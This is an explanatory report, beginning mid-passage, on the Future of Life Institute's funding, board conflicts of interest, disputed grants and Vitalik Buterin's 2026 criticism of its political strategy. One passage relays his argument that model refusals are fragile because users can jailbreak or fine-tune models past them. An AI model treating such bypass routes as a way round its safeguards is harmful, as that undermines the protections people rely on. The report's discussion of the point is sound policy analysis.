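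But hardly any of the 2023 research money passed through FLI's accounts. Of the 16 recipients, FLI reported paying only The Future Society, a policy group, that year. As with some of the 2022 grants, a donor-advised fund probably paid most of the others. If that fund kept supporting technical research in 2024 and 2025, the shift is smaller than the highlighted grants suggest. FLI did join the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 funding round for safety mechanisms built into AI hardware, but its annual report does not give the amount of its contribution.

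## Has the gift made FLI independent, and has FLI spent it as it should?

Buterin's gift freed FLI from needing to raise money from companies, governments or anyone else. It also left almost nobody outside FLI's five founders able to change its course. Buterin cannot change it either, and in March 2026 he publicly criticised the direction FLI had taken.

### Independence from donors

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants governments to regulate AI companies, so it has a reason not to depend on their money. It refuses donations from Big Tech and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. That includes Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, even though Musk paid for FLI's first research grants. FLI also takes no government funding. It says Buterin gave his money unconditionally and has "no formal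 or informal role" in its decisions.

FLI's accounts for 2025 support the claim. Nearly all of FLI's revenue that year came from the Lightcone Foundation, and the donations from everyone else would have funded FLI's work for about seven hours. Even if an AI company had secretly given all of those other donations, FLI could easily have done without the money.

The policy has gaps, though they look small. It covers donations to FLI but does not mention gifts to Lightcone, personal gifts from people who own stakes in AI companies, or investments. Most of Lightcone's money was in publicly traded securities at the end of 2022, and Form 990 does not require a charity like Lightcone to name the shares it owns. Large technology companies make up a big part of the US stock market, so a portfolio that tracked the market would have grown partly because of companies whose donations FLI refuses. Owning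 shares in those companies would give FLI a stake in the industry's success, but it would not give the companies leverage, because they cannot take the money back when FLI criticises them.

FLI can also refuse donations with little difficulty while its savings last. Once the savings run out, to keep spending at its 2025 rate it would need to raise about $46 million a year from donors who fit the policy.

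### Who can hold FLI to account

Most charities have to persuade donors to keep giving, which makes them explain themselves to outsiders. This is a crude form of accountability, since donors can be wrong. FLI instead gets its money from a foundation whose four directors in 2022 all sat on FLI's board.

The Future of Life Institute has no outsiders on its board. The five directors it lists are the five people who founded it in 2014.

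| Director | Other ties |
|---|---|
| Anthony Aguirre | FLI's chief executive; also a director of Lightcone |
| Max Tegmark | FLI's chair; president of Lightcone in 2022 |
| Meia Chita-Tegmark | Married to Tegmark; treasurer of Lightcone in 2022 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Past donor to FLI; investor in AI companies; director of Lightcone in 2022 |
| Victoria Krakovna | Has worked as a research scientist at Google DeepMind |

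The Future of Life Institute acknowledges Tallinn's donations. It says its conflict-of-interest rules bind him as they do the other four directors, and that no other donor influences its positions. It does not mention his investments in AI companies, including Anthropic. Those investments could give him reason to oppose strict AI rules, which might slow down a company he partly owns, or to support them, since they might protect it from new competitors. FLI's public positions show no sign of favouring such companies. The ban it called for in October 2025 would hurt every leading developer by prohibiting the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

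Krakovna's work is harder to reconcile with FLI's other policies. FLI has a pledge that discourages its fellows from joining Google DeepMind, on the grounds that such jobs create financial conflicts of interest. The pledge does not bind directors, but the reason for it applies at least as strongly to them.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid two of its directors in 2025, one $470,826 through its payroll and the other $333,185 in consulting fees. Its accounts do not name either director and describe the work only as "various services". The payroll payment probably went to Aguirre, who runs the organisation. Together, the payments made up 1.7% of FLI's spending that year, and US law lets charities pay directors reasonable amounts for their work. But outsiders cannot judge whether $333,185 was reasonable without knowing what the consultant did.

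FLI's main protection against abuse is its written *Conflict of Interest Policy*, which forbids anyone associated with FLI to use their position to benefit themselves, their friends or their relatives, or to further an outside interest or "personal agenda". This applies to every decision, including those that the policy's detailed procedures do not cover. The standard is demanding, and this board would find it hard to apply. If the directors voted on a payment to Tegmark or Chita-Tegmark and both stepped aside, only three people would be left to decide, all of whom have worked with the couple since 2014. FLI does not appear to publish a record of who steps aside from which decisions.

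FLI publishes its audits, and its auditors concluded that the 2025 statements present its finances fairly, which makes hidden losses or invented income unlikely. They gave no opinion on how well FLI's internal controls work, and judging whether a grant was wise is not part of an auditor's job.

The audit also shows that FLI and its sister organisations are closely entwined. Aguirre is a director of seven other nonprofits, including Lightcone, the Future of Life Foundation, Wise Ancestors and the Windfall Trust, a policy research group that began as an FLI project. At the end of 2025 the Future of Life Foundation owed FLI $959,308 for payroll and other costs that FLI had covered. FLI owed the foundation $430,343 for consulting fees. Sharing staff can save money, but Aguirre has a role at both organisations when one bills the other.

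### Two disputed grants

In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark replied that FLI learned of the paper's positions only during background checks a few months after the offer, and then immediately revoked the grant. FLI therefore seems never to have paid it.

The amount was tiny compared with FLI's assets, and according to Tegmark the checks worked. But they came after the offer, and a quick look at the newspaper should have been enough to prevent the offer. FLI's procedures may simply not have kept up with its growth.

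FLI's support for the Improve the News Foundation involved far more money. FLI gave it $3.25 million in 2021, a fifth of FLI's spending that year. Later grants from FLI and Lightcone brought the total to about $14 million, well above what the Buterin fellowships are likely to cost over a decade.

The problem with these grants is a possible conflict of interest. Improve the News is a related organisation, which means it shares directors or control with FLI, so Tegmark or another director may have had a say in the grants at both organisations. The label does not show what position Tegmark held at Improve the News in 2021, and Form 990 does not require filers to report who voted on a grant.

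FLI has a better defence on the purpose of the money. The grants programme it announced in 2021 covered media bias, and Buterin has confirmed that the plan FLI showed him included work of this kind.

### Buterin's objections

Buterin described that plan in a long post on X on 13 March 2026. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reproduces the opening lines, in which he says he is writing because people kept bringing up the donation and "connecting me to various policy actions that they take". In passages quoted in Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*, he recalled that FLI had presented "a comprehensive roadmap" covering biological, nuclear and AI risks. The roadmap also included work for peace and "pro-epistemics" initiatives, by which he meant helping people to know the truth when others are trying to mislead them.

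Malwa quotes Buterin as saying that FLI had since made "an internal pivot" to "cultural and political action as a primary method". He had raised his concerns with FLI several times before going public. He worried mainly about coordinated political campaigns backed by large sums of money. In a passage quoted in CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he wrote that such campaigns can provoke a backlash and "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile", even when nobody intends it.

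His example was biosecurity. He described FLI's main approach as building safeguards into AI models and biosynthesis devices, such as machines that make DNA to order, so that they refuse to produce anything dangerous. He considers this "very fragile". Users can jailbreak a model (find prompts that get around its refusals) or fine-tune it (train it further until it stops refusing).

He thought the strategy could lead from there to "very dark places". His reasoning seems to be that fine-tuning is easiest on open models, which anyone can download and modify, so someone who relies entirely on refusals has a reason to ban them. On this reading, once only companies' closed models were left, the next temptation would be to help "one good-guy AI company" dominate the world and to stop everyone else from catching up. Countries that were shut out would then treat the whole project as hostile.

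None of these steps is inevitable. A safeguard that an expert can bypass may still stop people with less skill, and a government can make DNA suppliers screen their orders without restricting open AI. Buterin was warning about "putting all your eggs" into refusals, and FLI's grants cover more than those. In 2024 it paid for research on nuclear war and on AI's effects on biological threats. Still, none of its largest US grants that year went to physical defences against pandemics, where Buterin thinks much of the effort should go.

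Buterin also argued that laws restricting dangerous technology often exempt national security organisations, although these can be the source of the danger, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026). He mentioned lab leaks from government programmes. This is an argument against exemptions as much as against laws, but it suggests that a campaign could get its law passed and still leave a large part of the risk in place.

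### What Buterin funds instead

Buterin prefers to build defences and give them away, an approach he calls d/acc, roughly "defensive acceleration". The idea is that better air filters, early detection of pandemics and hardware that is hard to hack protect everyone, without anyone having to decide who may use a dangerous technology. If the designs are open source, no single government or company controls them.

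Buterin had set out the thinking behind this before the dispute, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argued that some technologies make the world better much more reliably than others, and that some can reduce the harm others do. He also argued that people have to choose the right ones deliberately, because profit alone will not lead them there.

Shortly before his post, Buterin committed about $40 million to this work, much of it for secure hardware. That is nearly as much as FLI spent on everything in 2025. The two programmes may overlap, because FLI's highest-paid contractor in 2024 was a company working on hardware security. But their aims could differ, since Buterin wants hardware that protects its users' privacy, while FLI has also supported research on safety mechanisms built into AI chips, which could let others restrict what a chip's owner does with it.

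### How far they really disagree

FLI did not immediately reply when CoinDesk asked for comment on the post. Buterin relayed FLI's justification, which was that AGI is advancing so quickly that it has to act aggressively to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies. Aguirre expressed the same urgency in October 2025, when FLI published its statement on superintelligence. He warned that "time is running out" because superintelligence might arrive within one or two years, and he was counting on a widespread change in public opinion to stop it.

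If Aguirre's timescale is right, the case for spending on politics is strong. A PhD fellowship lasts five years, and new air filters would do little about an AI system that people could not control. FLI's policy and advocacy budget is also modest, at $5.3 million in 2024. However, spending less than the industry does not fully answer Buterin's worry, because any campaign large enough to influence the law is also large enough to cause a backlash. A smaller campaign would be a poor use of the money.

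FLI was already politically active before Buterin's gift. It released *Slaughterbots*, a campaign film against autonomous weapons, in 2017, and drafted a letter calling for laws against such weapons in 2018. Its emphasis has since changed. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, FLI now says its core mission is to "advocate for a human future", and argues that AI companies should have to meet safety standards, as airlines and pharmaceutical companies do.

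Buterin does not oppose all regulation. In a blog post quoted by Bitcoinist in January 2025, he wrote that slowing down harmful technology would mean "passing powerful regulations that may make powerful people upset". His March post also praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI had organised that month, because it united conservatives, progressives and libertarians, and people in America, Europe and China. Its supporters range from Steve Bannon to the American Federation of Teachers. Yet the declaration is plainly political. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until developers can prove it safe, compulsory testing of consumer AI products, and criminal liability for some executives. Buterin called it a good "philosophical path forward", but he may not accept every measure in it. He also welcomed FLI's research on how to keep AI from concentrating power.

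His objection is therefore mostly to campaigns that put one group in charge of everyone else. He developed it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), an essay that was not aimed at FLI. The essay replied to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had criticised the idea that worried employees of AI companies should quit and warn the public. Alexander wanted to keep another option open, in which the most safety-minded companies build the largest possible lead, pause just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and use the time to make it safe.

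Buterin replied that this is the same as openly seeking dominance, since both plans rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he expected that if several companies tried it, they would see each other as threats and end up in an arms race. He proposed combining public access to AI models with defences spread across society, cryptographic checks and international oversight.

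FLI is on Buterin's side of that argument. It called for a pause in training the most powerful models in 2023, and it discourages its fellows from joining leading AI companies. Their main remaining difference is over open models. A ban on superintelligence would have to cover open models, or developers could avoid it by publishing their work, but Buterin wants access to open models to be as wide as possible.

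Other critics object to FLI's priorities more than its methods. When FLI published its 2023 call for a pause, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted a view of AI that benefited FLI's supporters. She said that ignoring "active harms right now" was a privilege that some people did not have. Spending more on the defensive technologies Buterin favors would not answer that criticism, because he and FLI both give priority to possible future catastrophes.

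### What a donor may expect after an unconditional gift

Buterin has very little legal say in how FLI spends the money. FLI's accounts define money without donor restrictions as money that its management and board may use for any purpose that serves its main objectives. The tax authority or a state attorney general could intervene if FLI spent the money outside its charitable purposes. But campaigning about the dangers of AI is well within those purposes, and US charities may lobby within limits.

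Whether FLI owed Buterin anything more depends on what the roadmap was. If FLI was describing what it would do with the tokens, he could reasonably expect it to follow the roadmap for a while and to tell him when it changed course. If it was summarizing its thinking in 2021, he had no reason to expect the roadmap to last. Unrestricted gifts are valuable because they let a charity change its plans when circumstances change, and AI changed enormously between 2021 and 2026.

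Buterin thought he was giving $10 million to $25 million, but FLI received at least 20 times as much. A donor who knowingly gives half a billion dollars would normally ask for regular reports, payments in stages or a list of permitted uses. Buterin asked for none of these, and he was in a hurry because he expected the price of SHIB to collapse. FLI published a plan for $25 million, the top of his estimate, and has probably spent that much on the kinds of grants it described. It made no comparable public commitment about the rest.

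CryptoRelief, which received the other half of the tokens, spent part of its money on medical infrastructure in India and part on Balvi, Buterin's own research initiative, so he regained some influence over how it was used. He has no influence over FLI's share, which fits his wish in 2021 not to hold that kind of power himself.
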